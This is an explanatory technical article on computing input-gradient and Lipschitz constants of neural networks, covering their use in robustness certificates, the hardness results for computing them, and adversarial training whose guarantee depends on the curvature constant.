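# Computing the input-gradient Lipschitz constants of deep networks, and why it remains an open problem

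## Two constants and the certificates that use them

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures worst-case sensitivity, or how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount. The network's gradient, which gives the direction and rate of steepest change at an input, has its own Lipschitz constant. This input-gradient Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the gradient can change as the input changes.

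Researchers are interested in both constants largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Testing a network against known attacks gives no assurance about untried ones. A robustness certificate does, because it is a computed proof that no change to the input smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known constants, cautions that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

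Many certificates need a Lipschitz constant, and a loose value shrinks the certified radius. Tight values of the input-gradient constant are hard to obtain for deep networks. A related constant concerns changes to training data, and *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) called computing it efficiently for general neural networks an open question.

### Slope and curvature in one neuron

The Lipschitz constant L_f of a function f is the smallest number for which

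‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_f · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The function in question is the network's scores, one number per class, and not the label. As Brau and colleagues note, the label jumps at every decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one label can satisfy the inequality.

L_f can also be expressed in terms of derivatives. If f has a single output, its first derivatives form a vector, the gradient, and L_f equals the gradient's greatest length over the domain, provided the domain is convex. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the result in this form. If f has several outputs, their gradients form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian, and the norm of this matrix (the most it can stretch any vector) replaces the gradient's length. The second derivatives of a single-output function form a square symmetric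 matrix, the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes.

The neuron f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(u), where u = x₁ + 2x₂, is a simple example. Its gradient is the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(u), times the vector (1, 2). The slope peaks at 1 when u = 0, so L_f is the norm of (1, 2), which is √5, or about 2.24. The Hessian is −2·tanh(u)·(1 − tanh²(u)) times the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The matrix has norm 5, and the absolute value of the factor in front of it peaks at 4/(3√3), about 0.770, near u = ±0.66, so the largest Hessian norm is about 3.85. For a general neuron tanh(w·x), the two constants are ‖w‖ and about 0.770·‖w‖², so doubling the weights doubles the first and quadruples the second.

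### The input-gradient constant and the data constant

The input-gradient constant, M, is the smallest number for which

‖∇ₓf(x) − ∇ₓf(y)‖ ≤ M · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

with the network's parameters held fixed. When f has second derivatives, M is the largest norm of the input Hessian, 3.85 in the example above. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the definition to several outputs by putting the Jacobian in place of the gradient, and they call the result the curvature constant.

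The constant in the 2021 paper belongs to training. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters w by following the gradient of a loss ℓ(w; z), where z is a training example made up of features and a label. Xie and colleagues assume that some number L_Z satisfies

‖∇_w ℓ(w; z₁) − ∇_w ℓ(w; z₂)‖ ≤ L_Z · ‖z₁ − z₂‖ for all examples z₁ and z₂.

Here the gradient is with respect to the parameters, while the thing that varies is the data.

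| | Input-gradient constant M | Data constant L_Z |
|---|---|---|
| Function | a score or a difference of scores; in some papers the loss | the training loss |
| Gradient with respect to | the input x | the parameters w |
| What then varies | the input x | the training example z |
| Second derivative it bounds | the input Hessian, ∂²f/∂x² | the mixed derivative, ∂²ℓ/∂w∂z |
| Shape of that matrix | inputs by inputs | parameters by data coordinates |

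A neuron with one weight and one input shows that a bound on one constant does not bound the other. Suppose the neuron outputs tanh(wx) and this output is also the loss. The input-gradient constant is then M = 0.770·w². For the data constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is x·(1 − tanh²(wx)), and the derivative of this expression in x has a maximum absolute value of 1, reached at x = 0, for every w. The input-gradient constant is therefore 77 when w = 10 and 0.0077 when w = 0.1, while the data constant is 1 in both cases.

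The wording in the literature makes the two constants easy to confuse. In their remark on the open question, Xie and colleagues describe the constant as "w.r.t. data input", which would fit M equally well. Only their formal assumption shows that they mean L_Z. An earlier paper, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017), distinguishes the two. It assumes four constants for the loss, one for each way of pairing a gradient (in parameters or in data) with a change (in parameters or in data). Its L_zz is an input-gradient constant and its L_θz is the data constant. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) adopts the same four conditions but proves only the input-gradient one, by adding noise to the inputs. The condition on L_θz remains an assumption.

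### Why the activation function has to be smooth

Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so L_f is finite for an ordinary feedforward ReLU network. But M is generally infinite, because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Between −0.001 and 0.001, the slope changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 500. Between points a thousand times closer together, the ratio is 500,000, and it grows without limit as the points approach zero from opposite sides.

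A whole ReLU network behaves in the same way. It divides the input space into regions and computes an affine function, a linear map plus a constant, on each. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps where two regions with different gradients meet. M is therefore finite only if the gradient is the same everywhere, in which case the network is a single affine function and useless as a deep model. Similarly, there is no finite L_Z once a neuron has a bias b, because the derivative of ReLU(wx + b) with respect to b is a step function of x.

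The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero at almost every input. This is misleading about the network as a whole, because its gradient changes only at the kinks, which the computation misses. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) therefore restricts its curvature bounds to differentiable activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus. Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing ReLU with sigmoids or with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals z for positive z and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative z.

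Entesari and colleagues point out that ELU's first derivative is Lipschitz although its second derivative does not exist at zero, so a method that bounds changes in the Jacobian can handle ELU, while one that relies on the Hessian cannot. This holds only for α = 1. For any other α, the slope jumps at zero from α to 1, so ELU's first derivative, like ReLU's, is not Lipschitz.

### One input is cheap, all inputs are not

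For a smooth network, measuring curvature at a single input takes little work. The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product, which is the Hessian at x times a chosen vector v. It gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the input starts to move along v. Software can compute it without forming the full Hessian. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes the procedure, which goes back to Pearlmutter in 1994. A forward pass computes the rate of change of f along v, and a backward pass then differentiates that rate with respect to every input coordinate at once. According to Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, this takes the same order of computation as a gradient. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about twelve evaluations of the function.

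The full Hessian takes much more computation and memory. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the Hessian has 150,528², or about 22.7 billion, entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 91 gigabytes, or half that if the software exploits the matrix's symmetry. Building the matrix takes one Hessian-vector product per coordinate. At twelve network evaluations per product, that is about 1.8 million evaluations for one image.

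The norm of the Hessian can be estimated without computing the full matrix. Power iteration multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one and repeats, and the vector normally turns towards the direction of greatest curvature. A few dozen multiplications often give a good estimate. Computing M is harder because it depends on the curvature at more than one image.

M is instead the maximum of the Hessian norm over every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like images, so the curvature measured at any particular point is only a lower bound on M. Stopping power iteration early only lowers the estimate. Searching for the worst input by gradient ascent also gives only a lower bound, because the search may settle on a local maximum with no sign that a higher one exists.

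Sampling can greatly underestimate M. For tanh(10x), M = 77, but sampling the second derivative at every multiple of 0.5 gives a maximum magnitude of about 0.036. The second derivative is exactly zero at x = 0, and its peaks, near x = ±0.066, lie between grid points and are about 2,100 times higher than the sampled maximum.

A certificate instead needs an upper bound, a value that is provably not exceeded at any input. The usual method is to bound each layer's worst case from its weights and combine the results. The combined bound is generally too large because the layers' worst cases need not occur at the same input. A loose bound for a single function also weakens certificates. Some earlier papers gave the sigmoid function a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is 1/4. Using 1 didn't make any certificate false, but it made certificates smaller than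 necessary.

Singla and Feizi bracket the true constant between a proved upper bound and a lower bound taken from the largest Hessian eigenvalues they found on test images. The gap between the two bounds widens as their networks get deeper. The gap alone doesn't show how much of it comes from looseness in the upper bound and how much from larger eigenvalues at inputs outside the test set.

### From a constant to a radius

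Let h be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Its value at the input is the margin, and the prediction beats that rival for as long as h stays positive. Suppose L_f is the Lipschitz constant of h. A perturbation δ can lower h by at most L_f·‖δ‖, so the prediction survives every perturbation shorter than

margin / L_f.

With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each rival. Brau and colleagues instead use the Lipschitz constant L of the whole score vector. For Euclidean distances, they divide the score margin by √2·L, because the difference of two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector does.

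This first radius assumes that h could fall at its steepest possible rate all the way from the input to the boundary. Usually the slope at the actual input is gentler, and a bound on curvature limits how quickly it can steepen. Write g for the length of the gradient of h at the input and let M be the input-gradient constant of h. At a fraction t of the way along δ, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most M·t·‖δ‖. Adding up these changes along the path gives

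h(x + δ) ≥ margin − g·‖δ‖ − (M/2)·‖δ‖².

The right-hand side reaches zero at the positive root of a quadratic equation, and that root is the second certified radius:

(−g + √(g² + 2·M·margin)) / M.

Entesari and colleagues derive this closed form. Singla and Feizi's earlier certificate uses the same kind of information but computes its radius by numerical optimisation.

Suppose the margin is 2, the gradient length g is 1 and L_f is 4. The first radius is 2/4 = 0.5. The second depends on M:

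| M | Curvature radius | Compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | about two and a half times as large |
| 12 | 0.5 | equal |
| 2016 | 0.044 | about eleven times smaller |

As M approaches zero, the radius approaches margin / g, here 2, which would be the distance to the boundary if h were linear. Entesari and colleagues also prove a condition under which the curvature radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius. In the notation used here, the condition is M ≤ 2·L_f·(L_f − g) / margin, which gives the 12 in the table. It allows only a small M when the network's slope at the input is close to its maximum, so curvature has much more room to help when the network is far flatter at the input than at its steepest point.

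For large M the term g hardly matters, and the radius approaches √(2·margin / M). It shrinks like 1/√M, so a bound on M that is a hundred times too large makes the radius about ten times smaller. Overstating L_f by the same factor makes the first radius a hundred times smaller. The second radius's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because curvature grows with the square of the weights. Doubling the first layer's weights multiplies L_f by two and M by four if nothing else changes, and both radii halve at a point with the same margin and twice the gradient.

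Using a lower bound on M in the formula, instead of an upper bound, can give a radius that is too large. For example, a two-class classifier with margin tanh(10x) has its decision boundary at x = 0, so the input x = 0.5 is 0.5 away from it. The Lipschitz constant of 10 certifies a radius of 0.1, and the true M of 77 certifies 0.16. Both radii are sound, though smaller than the actual distance. With the lower bound of 0.036 from the half-unit grid, the formula returns a radius of 7.4, so the "certified" ball extends far past the boundary.

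Everything so far used global constants, which hold for all pairs of inputs. A local constant holds only for pairs inside a chosen region and is often much smaller. Over all inputs, tanh has a largest slope of 1 and a largest curvature of 0.770; for inputs of 2 or more, these fall to 0.071 and 0.136. (An anchored constant, which fixes one of the two points at the input of interest, serves a similar purpose.) A certificate that uses a local constant cannot reach beyond the region, and enlarging the region tends to increase the constant. Singla and Feizi tried both global and local constants on two-layer sigmoid networks that classify handwritten digits. For a network with standard training, the local bound raised the certificate from 0.5013 to 0.5847. For one trained to have low curvature, the increase was only from 1.6720 to 1.6831.

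### Two kinds of training-time defence

Both constants appear in training-time defences, which change how a network learns. These defences are of two kinds, which offer quite different protection. One kind prepares the network for perturbed test inputs. In the method of Sinha and colleagues, the defender replaces each training example with a nearby version that the current network handles badly, then trains on that version. The constant that matters most in this method is the input-gradient constant of the loss, which has to be small enough to make the search for these versions tractable.

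The other kind protects against altered training data. Xie and colleagues study federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and a central server merges their updates. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by adding a pattern to some of its training examples, so that test inputs carrying the pattern are later misclassified. In their method, the server limits the size of the merged parameters and adds random noise to them. The certificate guarantees that a fixed test input gets the same predicted label as it would have after training on clean data, as long as the planted change to the training examples is smaller than a radius inversely proportional to L_Z. Because this radius depends on L_Z directly and not through a square root, doubling the bound on L_Z halves the radius.

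The two radii limit different things even when they are equal. A radius of 0.5 from the first kind of defence limits an attacker's changes to the image being classified, while the same radius from the second kind limits the changes made to each poisoned example before training. The second kind gives no protection if someone then perturbs the test image in some other way.

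## Why a network's own Lipschitz constant is already hard to compute (2013–2026)

No known method efficiently computes L_f exactly for every network, even though L_f involves only first derivatives, and there are strong theoretical reasons to think that no such method exists. Researchers have therefore developed ways to compute upper bounds on L_f, where tighter bounds generally take longer to compute.

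### Multiplying the layer norms

A feedforward network alternates affine maps, each with a weight matrix and a bias vector, with activation functions. A weight matrix increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of its norm, and activations such as ReLU and tanh never increase distances, so the product of the matrices' norms is an upper bound on L_f. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this bound to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a 2013 paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. The bound takes very little computation because power iteration finds each norm separately.

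A network with one input and two ReLU neurons shows how loose the product can be:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x).

The first-layer weights (1, 1) have norm √2 and the output weights (2, −1) have norm √5, so the product bound is √10, or about 3.16. The slope of f is 0 for x < 0, −1 for 0 < x < 1, and 1 for x > 1, so L_f is 1, less than a third of the bound.

The product would equal the slope if the signal left the first layer in the direction to which the output layer responds most strongly, which is (2, −1). Here the signal leaves along (1, 1), which accounts for part of the excess. Switching neurons on and off can change the signal's direction only to a limited extent, and the steepest slope that any on–off combination could give is 2, with the first neuron on and the second off. The rest of the excess arises because this combination never occurs. The first neuron is on only when x exceeds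 1, and the second is then on too.

Misalignment can matter much more in deep networks. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case in which every matrix stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are random. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so its product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. They present this as the most that correcting for misalignment could improve the bound, because the layers of a real network are not independent and usually stretch several directions.

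For each pair of neighbouring weight matrices, the SeqLip method searches for the combination of on and off neurons that gives the largest norm, then multiplies these norms together. It can try every combination for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers it uses gradient ascent, which may miss the largest norm, so the result is an estimate and not a proved bound.

### Bounding all the neurons together

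In 2019, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which bounds the whole network's Lipschitz constant, L_f, by solving one optimisation problem. When the network's input changes, the value entering each neuron changes by some amount u and the value leaving it changes by v. The activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and u, which means that v·(u − v) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number, adds the results and chooses the multipliers that give the smallest bound on L_f.

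The search for the multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can handle such problems in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. For the two-neuron network above, the multipliers 2 and 1 prove a bound of 2, which is the best that LipSDP can do. LipSDP corrects the misalignment but still allows the impossible combination, because its matrix doesn't include the biases. Its bound must therefore also hold for 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose slope is 2 between 0 and 1.

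The matrix in LipSDP has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, so a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons needs 844 rows. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) compares LipSDP's results with exact constants from the paper's own method, LipMIP, on networks of this size that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. LipMIP uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1 for each neuron's state. LipSDP took about 21 seconds, and LipMIP took about 69 seconds on average.

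LipSDP's bound was about 2.1 times the exact value computed by LipMIP, and the product of norms was about 3.1 times that value. On smaller networks with ten inputs, the ratios were 1.4 and 11. These ratios exaggerate how loose LipSDP's bound is, because it covers all inputs and uses Euclidean distance, while LipMIP computed the constant over a limited region and with a different distance.

LipSDP needs much more computation as networks grow deeper or wider. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits LipSDP's single large matrix condition into a chain of smaller ones, one per layer. The split is exact, but ECLipsE chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, accounting only for the next layer's weights, so it may miss the best overall choice. For the network with 784 inputs, ECLipsE's largest semidefinite program has a matrix of 40 rows instead of 844.

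A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes one multiplier per layer from a formula, without solving a semidefinite program. On the two-neuron network, ECLipsE gives 2, the same as LipSDP, and ECLipsE-Fast gives about 2.35. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks, with bounds close to those of earlier methods and sometimes better. They also warn that the most accurate of LipSDP's three published variants can give a value below the true constant, as a later counterexample showed.

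### Counting the regions

For ReLU networks, a simple exact method is to compute the gradient on each affine region and take the greatest length. The two-neuron network has three regions, with slopes 0, −1 and 1.

The difficulty is the number of regions. In a two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an output layer, each neuron switches on at a hyperplane, a flat boundary such as a line in the plane. If n hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that they have no parallels or coincidental intersections, they divide d-dimensional space into

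C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n. For 100 neurons, the count rises as follows:

| Inputs | Regions | Time at a million regions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.005 seconds |
| 5 | about 79 million | 79 seconds |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ | 225 days |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an enumeration algorithm for networks with ℓ layers of at most n neurons each. Its running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), so each extra layer multiplies it by about n^d.

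Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the steepest region of every two-layer ReLU network in polynomial time, even one that skips some regions. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. Finding the steepest region is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible.

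Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. A special case shows how such a problem can arise from a network. Suppose all output weights are 1 and all biases are zero. The gradient in each region is then the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on, and L_f turns out to be the length of the longest such sum over all subsets of the weight vectors. If each neuron is recorded as 1 when it is included in the subset and 0 when it is not, every subset corresponds to a corner of a hypercube. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of these numbers, and maximising it is the same as minimising its negative, which is concave.

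NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that the constants are hard to compute for the networks people actually train, and LipMIP computed exact local constants for networks with 60 hidden neurons. NP-hardness also does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always approximates L_f closely, or one that is exact when the network has few inputs.

### Approximation is hard as well

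Jordan and Dimakis showed that even a rough approximation of the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute in the worst case for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. If N is the length of the network's description, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of order N^(1−c) of the true constant, for any fixed c above zero. This is true whether a change to the input is measured by its largest coordinate in absolute value or by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true.

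Their proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding the largest one is one of the hardest problems to approximate. The network has one input per vertex, and its first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex, which is on only if that vertex's clipped input is close to 1 and its neighbours' clipped inputs are all close to −1.

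The neurons of two adjacent vertices can't both be active, because each would require the other vertex's input to be close to −1. The active neurons therefore always correspond to an independent set. Conversely, setting the inputs of any independent set close to 1 and all other inputs close to −1 activates exactly the neurons of that set.

The output weights make each active neuron add 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When two active neurons depend on the same input, their contributions have the same sign and cannot cancel. For a path of three vertices, the largest independent set consists of the two ends. When the neurons for those two vertices are active, the gradient is (½, −1, ½), whose absolute values sum to 2, the size of the set. If the size of an input change is its largest absolute coordinate, L_f is the maximum of this sum over all inputs. An algorithm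 that approximated L_f would therefore approximate the size of the largest independent set equally well.

Froese and colleagues describe a shorter argument that also covers Euclidean distance. It is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network ever has a positive output. Passing the output through one more ReLU gives a three-layer network. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is greater than 0. Any algorithm that approximates the constant within some factor, however large, can therefore distinguish these two cases. Unless P = NP, the bound from a polynomial-time method such as LipSDP must be off by more than any chosen factor on some three-layer networks.

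### Few inputs do not remove the difficulty

The table above suggests that the problem might be manageable when the number of inputs is small. This case matters because researchers often assume that high-dimensional data, such as images, lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. The problem would count as manageable here if it were fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d, meaning that some algorithm solves it in time ρ(d)·N^c, where ρ may be any function of d but the exponent c does not depend on d. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of 2^d·N², which meets this definition, is about a billion steps, while N^d, which does not, is 10³⁰.

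Some questions about ReLU networks do meet this standard, such as whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Froese and co-authors posed the open problem of whether computing the Lipschitz constant also meets it at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. Froese and colleagues settled the question by proving that computing the constant of a two-layer ReLU network is W[1]-hard with respect to d. The proof first appeared in September 2025, and they extended it a year later. Computing the constant is therefore at least as hard as finding a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another, when k is the parameter. Researchers widely believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

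The theorem also implies that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time ρ(d)·N^o(d) for any function ρ. Here o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. Enumerating the regions of a two-layer network takes time of about n^d times a fixed power of N, so a better algorithm could reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor.

The graph-to-network construction of Jordan and Dimakis cannot show this, because it uses one input per vertex, so large graphs produce high-dimensional networks. Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and look for a clique with one vertex of each colour. Their network needs only one input per colour, whose value selects a vertex, plus one additional input. With T = k + k(k−1)/2, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if such a clique exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't. For three colours,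 these values are 288 and 280. This gap is enough to prove that exact computation is hard, but it is too small to establish much about approximation in two-layer networks.

Computing the Lipschitz constant gets harder as networks get deeper. Froese and colleagues prove that for a network with ℓ + 1 layers, the problem is W[ℓ]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems believed to be progressively harder. Even if d stays constant, the problem is hard when the number of layers grows.

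### Convex networks

A natural response to these results is to restrict the architecture. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Engineers use these networks in optimal control and other problems where convexity is useful. Minimising the output of an input-convex network takes polynomial time, but is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

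For two-layer input-convex networks, the Lipschitz constant is again the length of the longest sum of any subset of the weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. Biases do not affect it. How hard this sum is to find depends on the norm used to measure length.

The task is easy if a vector's length is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. For each coordinate, the algorithm adds up all the vectors with a positive entry there, then all those with a negative entry, and keeps the longest sum it finds. This takes only 2d sums, where d is the number of inputs. If length is instead the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, the algorithm can try each of the 2^d ways of assigning signs to the coordinates, add up the vectors that have a positive dot product with that sign pattern, and again keep the longest sum. The number of patterns depends only on d (it is 1,024 for ten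 inputs), so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

Euclidean length has no such short list of directions to check. Das, Froese and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (August 2026) that the Euclidean problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d. Their theorem covers every L_p distance with a rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, and enumeration is again essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis. Several other groups reached overlapping results independently, and an AI pipeline produced one of the proofs for the Euclidean case.

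Approximation is less difficult here than for general three-layer networks. For any fixed accuracy, such as 1%, Das and colleagues cite algorithms that are fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. These help when d is small, but for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs, the factor in the running time that depends on d can be enormous.

### What carries over to the input-gradient constant

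These theorems all concern L_f, and nearly all concern ReLU networks. They do not transfer directly to M, because M is generally infinite for ReLU networks. Smooth networks also have no affine regions to enumerate.

However, similar obstacles arise. A two-layer network that sums terms aᵢ·tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) has a Hessian equal to the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, each multiplied by aᵢ and by the second derivative of tanh at that neuron. Computing M requires finding the worst combination of these second derivatives that a single input can produce. Letting each one vary independently between −0.770 and 0.770 gives an upper bound, but as with LipSDP, this can include combinations that no input produces. Singla and Feizi's curvature bound for two-layer networks uses this kind of relaxation.

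A construction connects the two constants more closely, although it does not prove that M is hard to compute. Given a smooth function g with one output, we can add an input t and define F(t, x) = t·g(x). At t = 0, the Hessian of F has the gradient ∇g in its first row and first column and zeros everywhere else, so its norm equals the length of ∇g. For the neuron g = tanh(x₁ + 2x₂) at x = 0, the rows of the Hessian are (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its norm is √5, which is also the Lipschitz constant of g.

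If t stays between −τ and τ, the input-gradient constant of F lies between L_g and L_g + τ·M_g, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g and M_g is its input-gradient constant. So when τ is small, an accurate value of F's constant gives an accurate value of L_g. Turning this into a hardness theorem for M would require proving that L_g is hard to compute for smooth networks, and then building the multiplication by t from ordinary layers.

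The second derivatives of a network with several outputs form a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. Hillar and Lim proved in *Most Tensor Problems Are NP-Hard* (2013) that computing the spectral norm of a general third-order tensor is NP-hard. Measuring the curvature of such a network can therefore be hard even at a single input. Certificates that treat each rival class separately avoid this problem, because the Hessian of the difference between two class scores is an ordinary matrix.

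## Adversarial training whose guarantee depends on the input-gradient constant (2018)

Some defences need an upper bound on the input-gradient constant during training. Sinha and colleagues presented one such defence at a conference in 2018 and extended the paper in 2020. The constant M of the training loss determines whether gradient ascent is sure to find the worst-case training examples their method needs. The resulting guarantee is an upper bound on the average loss on perturbed test inputs.

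### An adversary that pays for every move

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest average loss over all data distributions close to the original one. Sinha and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average transport cost of turning one distribution into the other. The transport cost c(z, z₀) applies to each unit of probability moved from z₀ to z. In their experiments, c is the squared Euclidean distance between the features if the labels match and infinite if they differ, so the adversary can alter an image but not its label.

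A limit ρ on the Wasserstein distance limits the average cost of moving the examples, so the adversary can move some farther than others. If the cost is half the squared distance, moving every example a distance of 1 gives an average cost of 0.5. Moving a quarter of the examples a distance of 2 and leaving the rest alone gives the same average. A certified radius, by contrast, applies to each input separately.

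Finding the worst distribution within a fixed budget is intractable for deep networks. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a price, γ. The adversary may move an example as far as it likes, but pays γ times the transport cost:

φ_γ(z₀) = maximum over z of [ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀)],

where ℓ is the loss with the network's parameters held fixed. A higher γ makes the adversary weaker. The problem now splits into a separate search for each example. The training algorithm runs a few steps of gradient ascent from the original example (15 in most of the experiments), then updates the parameters using the loss at the point it has reached. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

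### The bound on worst-case loss

For every budget ρ and every γ ≥ 0,

worst average loss within budget ρ ≤ γ·ρ + average of φ_γ.

The bound holds because the average penalty for an adversary within the budget is at most γ·ρ, and its average loss minus that penalty cannot exceed the average of φ_γ. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the inequality becomes an equality with the best choice of γ. For a given γ, the bound is exact when ρ equals the average transport cost of the penalised adversary's moves.

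The inequality applies directly to a set of test examples. Extending it from the training examples to the population they came from adds a statistical error term, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The paper concedes that this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and its plots of the certificate omit it.

A bound on average loss also limits the error rate. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. When the network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average loss is certified to be at most 0.1, an adversary within the budget can cause errors on at most 0.1/0.693, or about 14%, of inputs.

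The inequality holds for any γ, but using it requires the true value of φ_γ or an upper bound on it. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, the computed value is too low and the certificate may be false.

### Why γ has to exceed the constant

Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum of a strongly concave function, which curves downwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The loss curves upwards by at most M, and subtracting the penalty (γ/2)‖z − z₀‖² adds a downward curvature of γ in every direction. If γ is greater than M, the penalised loss therefore curves downwards by at least γ − M, and gradient ascent approaches its single maximum at a geometric rate.

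The condition that γ exceed M is slightly stronger than necessary, because M also bounds downward curvature in the loss, which is harmless. But if the loss curves upwards by more than γ anywhere, the combined function is not concave, and gradient ascent loses its guarantee. Training changes M along with the parameters, so γ has to exceed M at every step.

The threshold depends on how the cost is scaled. The theorems assume that the cost has curvature of at least 1, and ½‖z − z₀‖² has curvature exactly 1. The experiments use ‖z − z₀‖², which has curvature 2, so γ > M/2 is enough. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in this second form.

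The gap between γ and M also affects the speed of training. The convergence theorem bounds how fast the gradient of the robust training objective can change with the parameters. For a twice-differentiable loss, this bound includes the term L_Z²/(γ − M). The data constant L_Z therefore affects training but does not appear in the bound on worst-case loss.

### What a loose bound costs

Suppose that an input has one coordinate, the cost is ½(z − z₀)², and the loss has slope 1 at z₀ and a constant curvature of 2. Moving the input by s raises the loss by s + s², so the adversary maximises

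s + s² − (γ/2)·s².

For γ > 2, the maximum is at s = 1/(γ − 2), so with γ = 3 the adversary moves the point by 1. At γ = 2, the penalty only cancels the curvature, and the expression grows without limit as s increases.

Now suppose the true curvature is still 2, but the best proven bound is 200. To be sure the problem is concave, the defender has to set γ to about 201. The adversary then moves the point by only 1/199, or about 0.005, so the network trains on examples almost identical to the originals.

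The larger γ also loosens the certificate. A budget of 0.5 allows a move of 1, which raises the loss by 2. With γ = 3, the certified rise is 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is exact. With γ = 201, it is about 100.5, and the certificate is exact only for a budget of about 0.000013, which allows a move of 0.005. When the bound on the input-gradient constant is large, this distance is roughly inversely proportional to the bound, whereas the curvature radius for a single input is inversely proportional only to its square root.

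### The paper's own bound for neural networks

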